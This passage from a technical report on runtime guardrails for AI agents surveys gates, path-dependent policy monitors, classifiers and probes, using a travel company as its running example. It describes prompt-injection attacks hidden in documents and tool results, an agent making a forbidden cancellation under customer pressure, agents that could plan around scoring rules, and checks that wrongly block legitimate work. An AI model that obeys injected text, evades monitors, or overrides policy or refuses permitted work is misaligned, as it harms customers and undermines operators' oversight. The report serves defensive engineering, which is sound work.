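The baggage gate was wrong 40 times out of 42. Reddy and colleagues credit the cancellation gate with almost all of the improvement because it is the only gate whose removal lowered success. But removing it lowered success by only 2 points, compared with the 12-point gain, so the removal figures are a weak basis for ranking the gates, and the precision counts are more reliable.

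Runtime checks can do more harm than good when they block legitimate actions. Kang and colleagues tested ToolGuard, a set of automatically generated code checks, on three stronger models and measured the share of airline tasks that succeeded in all four attempts. With ToolGuard, that share rose by 6 percentage points for GPT 5.4 but fell by 4 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and by 14 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers attribute the declines to ToolGuard blocking legitimate changes.

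Even a correct block may leave the customer without help. In one of Reddy and colleagues' tasks, the agent kept running into the same gate and failed all five times. Sankar and colleagues measured how often agents recovered from a refusal, using five fairly small models. After a bare refusal, the agents later met the missing requirement and completed the action in 34 of 620 cases, or 5.5 per cent. When the refusal named the violated rule and included a hint, they did so in 48 of 526, or 9.1 per cent. Many of the denied actions should never have gone ahead, so a low rate is partly desirable. Still, a company should give the reason with each refusal and hand the case to a person after two or three refusals.

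A warning is milder than a block. In one arm of their experiment, Zhang and colleagues returned a forbidden call once with the rule attached, then let it through if the agent repeated it. The success rate was 49 per cent, not clearly different from the 54 per cent with blocking. However, eight forbidden changes took effect with warnings, compared with none with blocking. Under pressure from a simulated customer, one agent repeated an ineligible cancellation "as a goodwill gesture".

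Reddy and colleagues' gates fail open, allowing the action if the gate crashes, so that a programming mistake does not stop legitimate work. That is reasonable in a benchmark, but in a system that issues refunds, any input that crashes the gate would also get past it.

### Auditing each gate

These results suggest a procedure for the travel company. The first four steps come before release.

1. **Test the rule against the policy.** Someone who has not seen the code writes a permitted and a forbidden case for every condition, including a booking made 23 hours and 59 minutes ago, one made 24 hours and one minute ago, and one with no recorded time. *ToolGuardian* (2026) also recommends mutation tests, in which an engineer deliberately damages a rule to find out whether any test fails.
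2. **Replay cases that staff handled correctly.** Every block here needs an explanation. When Zhang and colleagues did this with the benchmark's reference solutions, they corrected two rules. One had treated a switch between New York's LaGuardia and JFK airports as a change of destination. The other refused to cancel partly flown trips, as the written policy requires, but the reference solutions cancelled them anyway. A company that finds such a conflict has to decide whether the policy or the practice is wrong.
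3. **Count refusals for each pair of rule and tool.** Yu and colleagues' compiler turned an instruction to check that a bill is overdue before requesting payment into a ban on requesting payment for overdue bills. In recorded runs that had succeeded, the rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests. The same condition on another tool refused none of 44 calls, so an average over both tools would have hidden much of the problem.
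4. **Run the gate on live traffic without blocking.** Benchmarks contain many tempting requests, which inflates precision. At the travel company only 50 of 500,000 daily requests would break a rule. A gate that caught all 50 and wrongly stopped one legitimate request in 5,000 would make about 100 false blocks a day, a precision of 33 per cent.

After release, staff review all of a gate's blocks, or a random sample if there are too many. They should judge each block from the policy and the records, without relying on the gate's stated reason. A language model is a poor substitute for these reviewers. When Yu and colleagues had a model review 160 calls, it disagreed with their rule-based checker on 77 of them. In 30 of those cases, the model was wrong about facts in the records. Another 43 disagreements came from ambiguous wording, such as whether one "yes" covers several changes, which only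 the policy's owner can settle.

Precision estimated from a small number of blocks is very uncertain. If every block were an independent case, 161 correct out of 161 would put the true precision above 98 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, but 9 out of 9 would only put it above 72 per cent. Repeated runs of the same task are not independent, so the real uncertainty is greater.

Reviewers also need a sample of the calls the gate allowed, because precision does not measure missed violations. Zhang and colleagues applied their rules to 200 recorded runs of another model, gpt-4.1-mini. The rules flagged 48 runs, and 44 of those contained a wrongful change. But they caught just 28 of 41 runs in which the agent's only error was an extra change.

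The precision a gate needs depends on what each mistake costs. Suppose a correct block saves the company 420 euros and a false one costs 15 euros of a supervisor's time. Blocking saves money overall at any precision above 15/(15 + 420), or about 3 per cent. If a false block instead loses a customer worth 200 euros, the threshold rises to about 32 per cent. The company should rewrite a gate that falls below its threshold, or have it send cases to a supervisor instead of refusing them. After any change to the rule, the tool or the model, the count of correct and false blocks starts again.

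## Writing rules that depend on earlier actions

A gate checks each tool call separately, so it misses a violation made up of individually permitted calls. Suppose the travel company gives its agent a tool that reads passport records, because some airlines ask for passport numbers. One gate permits the read because the record belongs to the logged-in customer. Another permits an email to a hotel in Lisbon because the company routinely emails hotels. The email may contain the passport number if the agent has already read the record, but not if it sends the email first. A filter on outgoing mail would catch an exact copy of the number, but probably not one spelled out in words.

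Many rule languages cannot express rules that depend on earlier actions. Cedar evaluates each request regardless of what happened before (InfoQ, 2026). In August 2026 AWS introduced Dogwood, which adds conditions about earlier events to Cedar. With Dogwood, for example, a rule can stop an agent from contacting outsiders once the agent has handled confidential data.

### A rule as a function of the path

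Kaptein and colleagues write such a rule as a function with four inputs:

π(A, P, s\*, Σ) → a number from 0 to 1

A is the agent's identity, including its registered purpose and risk class. P is the path so far, with the type, input and output of each completed step. s\* is the proposed action, which has a type and an input but no output yet. Σ is the state that the company keeps across all its agents, such as which agent has read which category of data. The function returns the probability that carrying out s\* would break the rule. It must be deterministic so that an auditor with the same four inputs can reproduce that probability.

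Ordinary access control is a very limited case of this function. It returns 0 if the type of action is on the agent's list and 1 if it is not, and ignores everything else. The gates in the previous section also read the arguments and the database, but not the path. A prompt is not a function of this kind, because it doesn't evaluate the actions that the model proposes.

One of the paper's example rules covers data leaks. Every data source has a sensitivity level, and the company records the highest level the run has touched. If the proposed action sends data outside, the score is that level divided by the top of the scale. Otherwise it is 0. Say the travel company's scale runs from 0 for public fares, through 2 for bookings and 3 for passports, to 4 for staff medical files:

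1. The agent reads the booking. The highest level so far is 2.
2. It reads the passport record. The highest level rises to 3.
3. It proposes an email to the hotel. The score is 3/4, or 0.75.

A second rule limits the length of a run, and its score rises steadily to 1 at the maximum. The run has used 5 of its 50 permitted steps, counting model calls, so this rule gives 0.1. Kaptein and colleagues combine the scores into the probability that the action breaks at least one rule, which is 1 − (1 − 0.75)(1 − 0.1) = 0.775. If the company blocks everything above 0.7, the email does not go out. If the agent had written to the hotel first, the combined score would have been 0.02.

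The example also shows some weaknesses. A routine confirmation to the customer also leaves the company, so it scores 0.5 once the agent has read her booking, and the company would have to exempt her verified address. The combination formula treats the rules as independent, so it counts a fact twice when two rules react to it. Small scores also add up. Ten rules that each return 0.05 give a combined score of 0.40, which could stop an action that no single rule would stop on its own.

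The program can keep a few values, such as the highest sensitivity level, the number of steps and whether a person has approved anything, and update them at each step instead of rereading the whole path. These values include all the information about the path that is required to check any rule in the paper.

The paper reports no experiment. It describes a product from Kyvvu, the company where Kaptein and Khan work, but the product's scores express how serious a concern is, not a measured probability. Calibrating them would take many runs in which people had marked the real violations. Until then, a score of 0.75 does not mean a 75% chance of a violation, and the company is better off with yes-or-no rules, which, according to the paper, cover most practical needs.

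### Logical rules over a record of causes

A list of earlier steps gives their order but not which of them influenced the proposed action. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, present FORGE, a monitor that records influence as a graph. Its nodes are messages, tool calls and tool results, and an arrow runs from one event to a later one that it may have affected. The rules are in Datalog, a logic language designed for querying databases. In plain words, their main example is:

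```
tainted(e)  if  e is untrusted input
tainted(e)  if  e depends on an event d, and tainted(d)
secret(e)   if  e is sensitive input
secret(e)   if  e depends on an event d, and secret(d)
deny(a)     if  a sends data outside, and tainted(a), and secret(a)
```

The second and fourth rules are recursive, so a label follows a chain of influence of any length. Suppose an agent has to summarise a supplier's document, which contains a hidden instruction to send out internal data. The agent reads the document and an internal file, then proposes an email to an outside address. The labels from the document and the file both reach the email through the graph, so FORGE blocks it. FORGE would allow an email that depended only on the supplier's document.

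Palumbo and colleagues tested this rule, and a stricter one based on security clearances, on an agent running on GPT-4.1-mini. When only a prompt told the agent not to leak data, it sent top-secret plans to the attacker in all five trials. With FORGE, it never sent them in any of three configurations, and it still completed the harmless task every time. Five trials are few, but chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The average time per task rose from 5.3 seconds to between 7.6 and 11.1 seconds, mostly because the agent makes more model calls after being blocked.

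A second test used a system of several agents that look up drug labels in a US Food and Drug Administration database. Each agent session needs its own approval before it queries the database. Without FORGE, the agents made 40 unauthorised queries in 15 runs. With FORGE, they made none, and all 15 answers were still correct. The mean time rose from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds. When refused, the agents requested approval and tried again. They recovered far more often than the agents that Sankar and colleagues tested, probably because the refusal in this test had a single, easy remedy.

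On tau2-bench, with three stronger models, average success rose from 74.7 to 81.5 per cent in the airline tasks and from 86.3 to 87.4 per cent in the retail tasks. Many of these rules concern single calls, so the result is weaker evidence for rules that depend on earlier actions. The checks can be fast, as the median decision took under a millisecond and runs took less than 7 per cent longer.

The guarantee holds only if FORGE intercepts every relevant action and its graph contains every relevant influence. Code can bypass interception by opening a raw network connection, so an agent that can run programs still needs a sandbox.

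### Rules about order, checked by a solver

One of the example rules from Kaptein and colleagues blocks an external action unless the path contains a human approval. Read literally, this rule lets one approval early in the run allow every later email. The rule has to tie the approval to a particular email, and *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a rule language that can do this. Its six patterns include rules that an event may never happen, may happen only after another event, or must follow another event within a set number of steps. A rule can also use a variable to require that two events concern the same thing, as in "a cancellation of booking x needs an earlier confirmation of booking x".

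In a travel-company run, the customer confirms the cancellation of booking K17, but the agent mixes up the digits and proposes to cancel K71. VIGIL turns the run into a list of facts and the rule into a condition on each step. Here, the condition is that some earlier step confirms K71. VIGIL gives the facts and the condition to a constraint solver, a program that checks whether a set of statements can all be true together. No earlier step confirms K71, so the facts contradict the condition and VIGIL blocks the call. The solver also reports which condition failed, so the refusal can identify the step at fault.

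Li and colleagues tested VIGIL on 152 recorded runs in which agents used skills, which are downloadable packages of instructions. People had labelled 72 runs as violations. VIGIL caught 69 of these (95.8 per cent) and wrongly flagged 8 of the 80 clean runs, a precision of 89.6 per cent. Two systems that examine only the pending action caught 34 and 40 violations. Claude Opus 4.6, reading each whole run as a judge, caught 48 and wrongly flagged 5 clean runs. VIGIL and the judge performed about equally on another benchmark, where a single action usually reveals the violation, so VIGIL's advantage is specific to rules about order and identity.

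VIGIL missed a violation when a script wrote an archive without encryption and deleted the original, all within one tool call. Its false alarms came from the translation step, in which a language model turns a skill's written rules into formal ones. In one case the model dropped the word "bulk" from a rule about bulk calendar changes, and VIGIL then flagged a single edit. Translation took an average of 4.05 of the 4.38 seconds per run, while the solver took 0.27. A company with stable rules can translate them once, have a person correct the result, and then run only the solver.

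It should certainly correct them, because violations are far rarer at the travel company than in the test. With VIGIL's error rates, it would wrongly stop about 50,000 legitimate requests a day while catching about 48 violations. In a more realistic trial with 216 runs of published skills, 34 of VIGIL's 44 alerts were genuine. One skill, from the data company Databricks, required the agent to stop if a command-line tool was out of date. The agent carried on even though its version check did not confirm a suitable version.

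Some runs follow every rule about order but still go beyond what the user authorised. Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Authorization Consistency Checking for MCP-based Agentic Workflows*, give the example of an assistant that is allowed to read a calendar to find free slots, but goes on to search related emails and message a colleague. Their check starts from the user's original grant and lets each accepted step pass on no more authority than it received. It missed none of 1,008 forbidden workflows, while the best simpler check missed 509. Those workflows came from templates that matched the check's own rules, so the result on plans written freely by a language model is more informative. There it caught 92.8 per cent, against 68.8 per cent. The prototype blocks any step that draws on two earlier steps, so it would not allow an assistant to compare a booking with a fare table.

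### Sensitivity labels that travel with data

A script like the one VIGIL missed is a single event at the level of tool calls, but a series of file and network operations at the level of the operating system. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026), a project led by Google DeepMind, enforces rules at that lower level. In its example, the agent uploads a harmless report to an outside site with one command, copies a confidential inventory over the report with a second, and then runs the first command again. The first and third commands are identical, so a rule based only on the command must allow both or neither.

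Tether attaches labels to files and to the agent's context, which is everything the model has read so far. Confidentiality labels run from "public" through "internal" and "sensitive" to "secret", and a second scale marks data as trusted or untrusted. When data from two sources mix, the result takes the stricter label on each scale. The main update rules are:

- Reading a file raises the label of the context to at least that of the file.
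- Writing from the context raises the label of the file to at least that of the context.
- Copying a file gives the copy the label of the original, or that of its new folder if that is stricter. The context does not change, because the model has not read anything.
- Uploading changes no label, but a rule can check the labels first.

In the example, copying makes the report "sensitive", so Tether refuses the second upload. Passing the inventory through five temporary files would make no difference. Sistla and colleagues contrast Tether with Dogwood, which keeps a history of events but no labels on files, so its rules can follow data only through a fixed number of copies.

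To find out what a command does, Tether runs it on a temporary copy of the file system, records its requests to the operating system and holds back its network traffic. Tether applies the changes if the rules permit everything it observed, and discards them otherwise. The record does not show how a program used what it read, so when a program reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats the second file as containing the first one's contents.

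Sistla and colleagues wrote their rules in Lean, the proof language that Sankar and colleagues also used, and proved seven properties of their policy. One is that if the agent's context starts without secret data, no permitted sequence of actions, however long, brings any in. The proofs take the list of actions as given and do not cover the step that derives it from operating-system records. The evidence for that step is weaker. An attacking agent succeeded in 40 per cent of attempts against an early version and, after repairs, in none against the third. Anderson's warning about failed attacks also applies to this result.

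On recorded runs of coding agents from two benchmarks, Tether blocked all 344 attacks and wrongly blocked 74 of 1,590 harmless runs (4.7 per cent). Claude Code's auto mode, in which a model (here Claude Sonnet 5) reviews each command, caught 91.6 per cent of the attacks, with 9.7 per cent false alarms. Given Tether's policy as text, it raised fewer false alarms (3.5 per cent) but caught fewer attacks (89.2 per cent). These results cover only runs in which Tether can model every action, which excludes runs that use background programs or databases. The policy's writers also refined it on runs from the benchmarks, so Tether would probably do less well on new runs. The tracing was slow enough to hold up the experiments, and the paper recommends a faster method for serious use.

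### What a monitor can enforce by watching and stopping

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) established a limit for every monitor that observes a system's steps and halts it before a violation. Such a monitor can observe only one run, and only the part that has already happened, so whether a run violates the policy must depend on that run alone. A partial run that the monitor stops must already be unacceptable, whatever might have come next. Every violation must also become apparent after a finite number of steps. Policies that meet all three conditions are "safety properties", which require that some bad thing never happens.

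Schneider's example is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. It needs a monitor with two states, "no file read" and "file read". The first read moves the monitor to the second state, where sending is not allowed. The passport rule has the same form and needs one bit of memory. Basin (2012) also counts history-based access rules as enforceable.

Two kinds of policy fall outside the limit. One is an open-ended obligation, such as "every customer whose flight is cancelled eventually gets a refund". However long the customer has waited, the agent could still pay tomorrow, so the run has never definitely failed while it is still going. VIGIL can check such rules only when the run ends. A 14-day deadline makes the failure detectable, but stopping the agent on day 15 does not pay the customer. The monitor would have to take actions itself, for instance by starting the refund.

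The other is an exact ban on information flow. The email to the hotel reveals something about the passport if a different passport would have led to a different email, and checking this requires comparing several possible runs. A monitor can therefore only enforce a stricter rule instead, such as "no email to outsiders after reading a passport". Schneider points out that a stricter rule still guarantees the original one but may also forbid harmless runs, and in the extreme case forbids every run.

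### Over-blocking as labels accumulate

Labels are a substitute of this kind, and they cause more needless restrictions as a run gets longer. Once the model has read a passport record, no program can tell which words of its later output are based on that record, so everything it writes from then on gets the same label. Of Tether's 74 false alarms, 17 came from events such as a search through the whole disk, which opened secret files and so restricted the agent for the rest of the run, even if it used nothing from them.

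Palumbo and colleagues measured the downsides on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers try to redirect an agent by hiding text in tool results. They ran 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacks five times each on GPT-4o. In every configuration below, the harness also repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results.

| Additional defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
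|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% |
| A model preselects the tools for the task | 3.1% | 73.4% |
| FORGE, with labels on the whole context | 0.6% | 33.2% |
| FORGE, with rules on each action's arguments | 0.9% | 62.5% |

When labels apply to the whole context, the agent cannot take any consequential action after reading anything untrusted, and it fails two in three tasks. The rules on arguments instead check whether the user requested the effect and where the recipient or target came from. With these rules, the agent completes nearly twice as many tasks with almost the same protection. It completes even more with the tool preselection, but that lets through about three times as many attacks as the rules on arguments. The preselection may well be the better choice for an agent that can only draft replies, but probably not for one that handles passports.

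The travel company can avoid much of the problem through the design of its tools. It can start each customer's request with an empty context, so that labels from one case do not carry over to the next. One tool could send the passport number directly from the record to the airline without putting it in the model's context. Another could check whether a passport is valid for the trip and return only "yes" or "no", with a lower label that the data protection officer has approved. After a model update, the company should monitor how many actions are blocked, because a model that reads more records before it acts will collect more labels under the same rules.

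### State shared between agents

Some violations involve several agents. Kaptein and colleagues describe a bank that separates its advisory staff from its traders. The advisory agent reads about a pending deal and delegates a task to the trading agent, which combines information from both sides even though each agent stayed within its permissions. Only the shared state Σ contains both facts. When a sub-agent finishes, the main agent should at least inherit the highest sensitivity level that the sub-agent touched.

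Shared memory has the same effect without any delegation. OpenClaw, a personal assistant, can serve several people through separate chats that all draw on one memory, so one person's private details can surface in another's chat. Palumbo and colleagues' graph can trace that path if the software records every read from and write to the memory.

Checks can also fail when agents act at nearly the same time. Suppose one agent saves a passport number in a shared note and another emails the note a fifth of a second later. If the label takes half a second to arrive, the check on the email uses outdated information. Kyvvu's product accepts such short delays and may miss violations when many agents act at once. FORGE makes each check wait until it has received every event that could have influenced the proposed action. This prevents the error with the note, but not errors involving actions that don't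 influence each other, such as two separate refunds. If the company has paid out 9,800 euros of a daily limit of 10,000, and two agents each propose a refund of 150 euros at the same moment, both checks can pass even though the refunds together exceed the limit. To prevent this, the payment service has to reserve the amount and update the total in one indivisible operation.

### Rules that still need judgement

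All of these systems track where data came from and the order of events, but not what a text means. If a coding agent adds a harmful line to a file it has permission to edit, the labels give no sign of a problem. Sistla and colleagues found that recognising the attack would require inspecting content in 28.2 per cent of runs in one benchmark and 22.1 per cent in the other. The same problem arises at the travel company when an email gives the hotel the right booking details but a false reason for the cancellation.

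Kaptein and colleagues note that their framework assumes the agent does not plan around the rules. An agent with long-term memory and access to its own scores could learn to reach a forbidden result through steps that each score low. They considered the assumption reasonable for the agents of early 2026, but fragile.

A rule can use a classifier to check a condition that the rule's own logic can't. FORGE, for example, allows a classifier's output as a condition in a Datalog rule, so the company could write "deny if the email goes to a hotel and the classifier finds medical information in it". The rest of the rule is still exact, but it won't block an email if the classifier fails to detect the medical information.

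## Adding classifiers where no exact rule can be written

A gate can't check a rule such as "give no dangerous advice" because the rule specifies no amount, recipient or record. Suppose a customer tells the travel company's agent that she went scuba diving this morning and asks to move to a flight this afternoon. The agent replies that a seat is available at three o'clock. Flying so soon after a dive can cause decompression sickness, but the reply contains no suspicious words, and it would be harmless to a customer who hadn't been diving.

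For rules like this, the company needs a classifier, a program that estimates how likely a text or action is to break the rule. Since a classifier returns a score rather than proof, the company also has to choose what score triggers a response and what that response is.

### Guard models, judges and probes

A guard model is a language model trained to sort text into permitted and forbidden. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the guard models that Anthropic built to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples based on a written policy. An earlier version used one classifier for the user's message and another for the answer. The newer "exchange classifier" reads both together. This helps in cases like the diver's, where the reply is dangerous only because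 of her message. The exchange classifier needed about 50 per cent more computation than the earlier pair.

A judge is a general-purpose model that receives the policy in its prompt. It needs no training, so the company can change the rule by editing a paragraph. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) reports costs and response times for two OpenAI models in this role. GPT-4o-mini cost $0.017 per 1,000 queries and took a median of 0.67 seconds, while GPT-4.1 cost $0.223 and took 1.15 seconds. At 500,000 requests a day, the travel company would pay about $9 a day for GPT-4o-mini or $112 for GPT-4.1, if its requests were as short as those in the test.

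The delay a judge adds may matter more than its price. Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Guardrail*, describe a judge that Uber runs on its customer-facing agents, once before the agent starts work and again before the user receives the answer. They wanted nine in ten checks to finish within 100 milliseconds. Models called through OpenAI's and Anthropic's services could not do this consistently, so Uber runs an open-weight model on its own hardware. Running the judge in the background also avoids the delay. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design, notes that OpenAI sometimes does this with its own reasoning judge. A background check can alert staff, but it may finish too late to stop the agent's action.

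An activation probe is a small classifier that reads the numbers a model computes internally instead of the model's text. The simplest kind multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. The model has already computed the numbers, so the probe adds very little work. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or part of a word), compared with about 8 billion for a separate guard model with 4 billion parameters. A probe can also score each token as the model writes it, so the software can stop an answer partway through.

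The travel company probably can't use a probe. As *Exstill* points out, a probe needs access to the model's internals, which an application that rents its model from another provider doesn't have. A probe also has to be trained for each model, and one left unchanged after a model update can fail badly. In the worst case measured in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026), false alarms rose from 1.01 to 15.12 per cent.

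### Setting a threshold

To set a threshold, the company scores a large set of harmless requests and picks the value that, say, only 1 per cent of them reach. It then scores a set of known violations and measures what share reach it. These two rates are the classifier's operating point. Lowering the threshold catches more violations but raises more false alarms.

Choosing the false-alarm rate in advance is simple, but it doesn't explain why 1 per cent is right. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, make the trade-off between false alarms and missed attacks explicit for a Google DeepMind system that detects requests for help with cyberattacks. They choose the threshold that minimises a weighted average of error rates. False alarms on ordinary traffic have a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on harmless security questions that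 resemble attacks 2. One percentage point of false alarms on ordinary traffic therefore counts as much as ten points of missed attacks. Real attacks are very rare in the traffic, so each point of false alarms affects far more people than each point of missed attacks.

The resulting rate applies only to traffic like the calibration set. Anthropic's first *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) wrongly flagged 1.50 per cent of the chemistry questions in a general-knowledge test and 26.05 per cent of the chemistry questions in a harder, specialist test. A travel company that calibrated on hotel bookings could see a similar jump in wrongly flagged requests when it starts selling diving holidays.

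A classifier's false-alarm rate also depends on whether it is measured per message or per conversation. If a classifier wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless messages and its errors are independent, a conversation of 20 harmless messages has an 18 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) therefore sets its probe's thresholds by the share of whole harmless sessions that the probe flags.

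### Feeding the score into a fixed rule

As in FORGE, the score can be one condition in a fixed rule instead of deciding the case alone:

```
before a refund:
    if amount > booking price:            DENY
    if score is missing or score >= 0.5:  ESCALATE to a supervisor
    otherwise:                            ALLOW
before a final answer:
    if score is missing or score >= 0.9:  send a standard reply instead
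    otherwise:                            ALLOW
```

In this rule, the score can only make the outcome stricter. Even the lowest score does not permit a refund above the booking price, so someone who fools the classifier still cannot exceed that limit. The rule also covers missing scores, which are routine. At Uber, 2.1 per cent of prompts exceed the classifier's length limit, and the software rejects them without running the model.

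The consequence can also be milder than a refusal. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it had a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer the queries that its safeguards flagged. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the safeguards were set cautiously and triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average. Outright refusals at that rate would have been much harder to justify. The travel company could similarly give the diver a standard reply about flying after a dive, with a link to medical guidance.

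### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose the travel company, which receives 500,000 requests a day, 50 of them violations, buys a classifier that detects 90 per cent of violations and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless requests.

- Violations flagged: 0.90 × 50 = 45
- Harmless requests flagged: 0.01 × 499,950 ≈ 5,000
- Share of flags that are right: 45 / 5,045 ≈ 0.9 per cent

Fewer than one flag in 100 is correct. If staff spent three minutes on each flag, they would need about 250 hours a day to find 45 violations. Blocking every flagged request without review would turn away 5,000 customers.

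Better detection would hardly help. If a classifier caught all 50 violations but raised the same number of false alarms, only 1 per cent of its flags would be correct. For half the flags to be correct with 90 per cent of violations detected, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009 per cent, or 9 in 100,000. A small test cannot establish such a low rate. The GPT judges described above flagged none of 150 harmless queries, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for their false-alarm rate extends to 2.5 per cent, which would mean up to 12,500 false alarms a day at the travel company.

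The same classifier would be quite useful against a common problem. If 10,000 of the daily requests were off-topic, such as those for homework help, the same error rates would give 9,000 correct flags and 4,900 wrong ones, so about 65 per cent of the flags would be correct.

Pal and colleagues accepted more missed attacks in order to block fewer legitimate requests when they chose Uber's model. The model they deployed let through 15 per cent of general attacks, compared with 11 per cent for the smallest candidate. But the smallest candidate approved only 49 to 67 per cent of legitimate requests, while the deployed model approved 99 to 100 per cent.

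### A cheap first stage and a careful second one

The travel company can reduce false alarms by having a second, more careful classifier check the requests that the first one flags. The second classifier can be slow and expensive because it processes only a small part of the traffic. This table shows the result under different assumptions. The percentages for the second stage apply only to the requests that reach it.

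| First stage (detection / false alarms) | Second stage (detection / false alarms) | Requests sent to second stage | Violations caught | Harmless requests flagged | Share of final flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% / 1% | none | none | 45 | 5,000 | 0.9% |
| 90% / 1% | 90% / 2% | 5,045 | about 41 | 100 | 29% |
| 90% / 1% | 90% / 20% | 5,045 | about 41 | 1,000 | 4% |
| 98% / 5% | 90% / 2% | about 25,000 | 44 | 500 | 8% |

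In the second row, staff have about 140 flags a day to review, which takes seven hours at three minutes each. But about four more violations get through, because a violation is now caught only if both stages flag it.

The third row shows the most important assumption. A harmless request that the first stage has flagged is usually a difficult case, such as a question about travelling with prescription opioids, and the second stage may well flag it too. Measuring the second stage's false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic would therefore give too low a figure, so the company should measure it on requests that the first stage has flagged.

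In the fourth row, the company lowers the first threshold. It can do this because a flag now leads only to a second check, not a refusal. This recovers most of the lost detection, but the second stage has to process five times as much text, and false alarms rise to 500.

The two stages are most useful together if they make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that, on attempted attacks, a probe's scores matched a text classifier's less closely than two text classifiers' scores matched each other. They also found that combining the probe with the small text classifier stopped more attacks than combining the two text classifiers.

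### Results from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI

Anthropic's production system follows this design. A probe scores every exchange and sends about 5.5 per cent of traffic to a guard model. For those exchanges the final score is 0.55 times the probe's raw score plus 0.45 times the guard model's, so the second stage adds to the first one's evidence without replacing it. Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025 without letting it block anything. They compare it with three earlier designs:

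| System | Computation (earliest system = 100) | Serious weaknesses found / attack attempts | Share of production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for message and answer | 100 | 13 / 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 / 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two guard models in sequence | 27.8 | 5 / 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then guard model | 3.5 | 1 / 198,000 | 0.050% |

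The saving in computation is the clearest result. The last three systems have too few weaknesses between them to rank their security, and the final system would refuse slightly more queries than the two before it. Nobody knows how many of the refused queries were real violations, so the refusal rate gives an upper limit on the false-alarm rate rather than the rate itself. If the travel company's system flagged 0.05 per cent of requests, it would flag 250 a day, and at most 50 of those flags could be right. The company's actual rate could easily be higher, because "dangerous advice" is a vaguer category than help with weapons.

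Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared probes with judges. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a judge, wrongly flagged 0.3 per cent of ordinary coding prompts and 14.1 per cent of harmless security questions, and it missed 8.6 per cent of short attack requests. The probe they selected wrongly flagged 0.7 per cent of the coding prompts and 6.7 per cent of the security questions, and it missed the same share of attacks, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. When the probe decided the clear cases and passed the uncertain 8 per cent to Flash, the combination made fewer errors than either alone, although the margins of uncertainty are wide.

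Long inputs caused the most trouble. A simple probe that averaged over the whole prompt missed 99 per cent of attack requests in very long prompts, because a few harmful sentences hardly change an average over hundreds of thousands of tokens. The selected probe, which averages over ten tokens at a time and uses the highest average, missed 3 per cent. This matters for agents because their prompts grow with every tool result.

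Reflection AI, which develops the open model Beam, tested a probe by Alfano and colleagues on long agent sessions. The probe keeps a running memory of the session, so each score takes account of earlier messages. With thresholds set so that each method flagged at most 5 per cent of harmless sessions in a calibration set, the probe found 93.1 per cent of harmful passages and a judge running on the model Kimi K3 found 72.7 per cent. An AI system had labelled the passages, so these figures partly measure agreement with that system. The probe flagged 0.56 per cent of 3,217 harmless coding sessions. The judges flagged at most 0.09 per cent, but they scored whole sessions at once, while the probe had to score every token as it arrived. The judges also did better on single requests at low false-alarm rates, so the probe's advantage seems specific to long sessions.

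With 64 simultaneous users, the probe reduced the model's output by 4.8 per cent and raised the median wait for the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Running the probe on an extra graphics processor cut the loss of output to 0.6 per cent.

All these detection rates assume that violations arrive at random, but an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 10 per cent chance of getting past the classifier, 20 attempts would give an 88 per cent chance of at least one success. Kramár and colleagues say that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. Specialists outside Anthropic's bounty programme defeated its pair of guard models, though with substantial effort. When Alfano and colleagues replayed recorded attacks that had succeeded against Beam, the probe flagged most of them, but it missed at least one in 16 of 88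 kinds of forbidden behaviour. Those attackers had not known about the probe, and one who did would probably do better. The travel company should therefore keep a fixed limit on any action where a mistake would be unacceptable, such as a large refund.

### Releasing a changed classifier

Companies often have to change classifiers to block more or less. In summer 2026 Anthropic did both with Fable 5. It first added a classifier against a technique that had defeated the model's safeguards. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported that this blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a month later the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85 per cent to reduce false alarms. Blocking more can cause false alarms and blocking less can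 let harmful requests through, and Uber's Persona Guardrail has a release process designed to catch both errors.

Persona Guardrail judges whether a message fits the agent's purpose. Each agent has written lists of permitted and forbidden intents, so most changes can be made by editing the lists without changing the model. On a benchmark that Pal and colleagues built, a judge with only a general description of the agent caught 57.3 per cent of out-of-scope messages. With a list of permitted intents, it caught 83.3 per cent, rising to 93.5 per cent after one revision. It blocked about 3.7 per cent of legitimate messages throughout. With only a list of forbidden intents, it caught 14.5 per cent of out-of-scope messages, because no list can cover everything outside an agent's purpose.

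Nobody edits the lists that are in force. An engineer copies them, changes the copy and freezes it as a snapshot, and the same snapshot goes through every later stage. Uber tests it on three pools of examples:

- a "golden" pool of clear cases that every version must continue to get right
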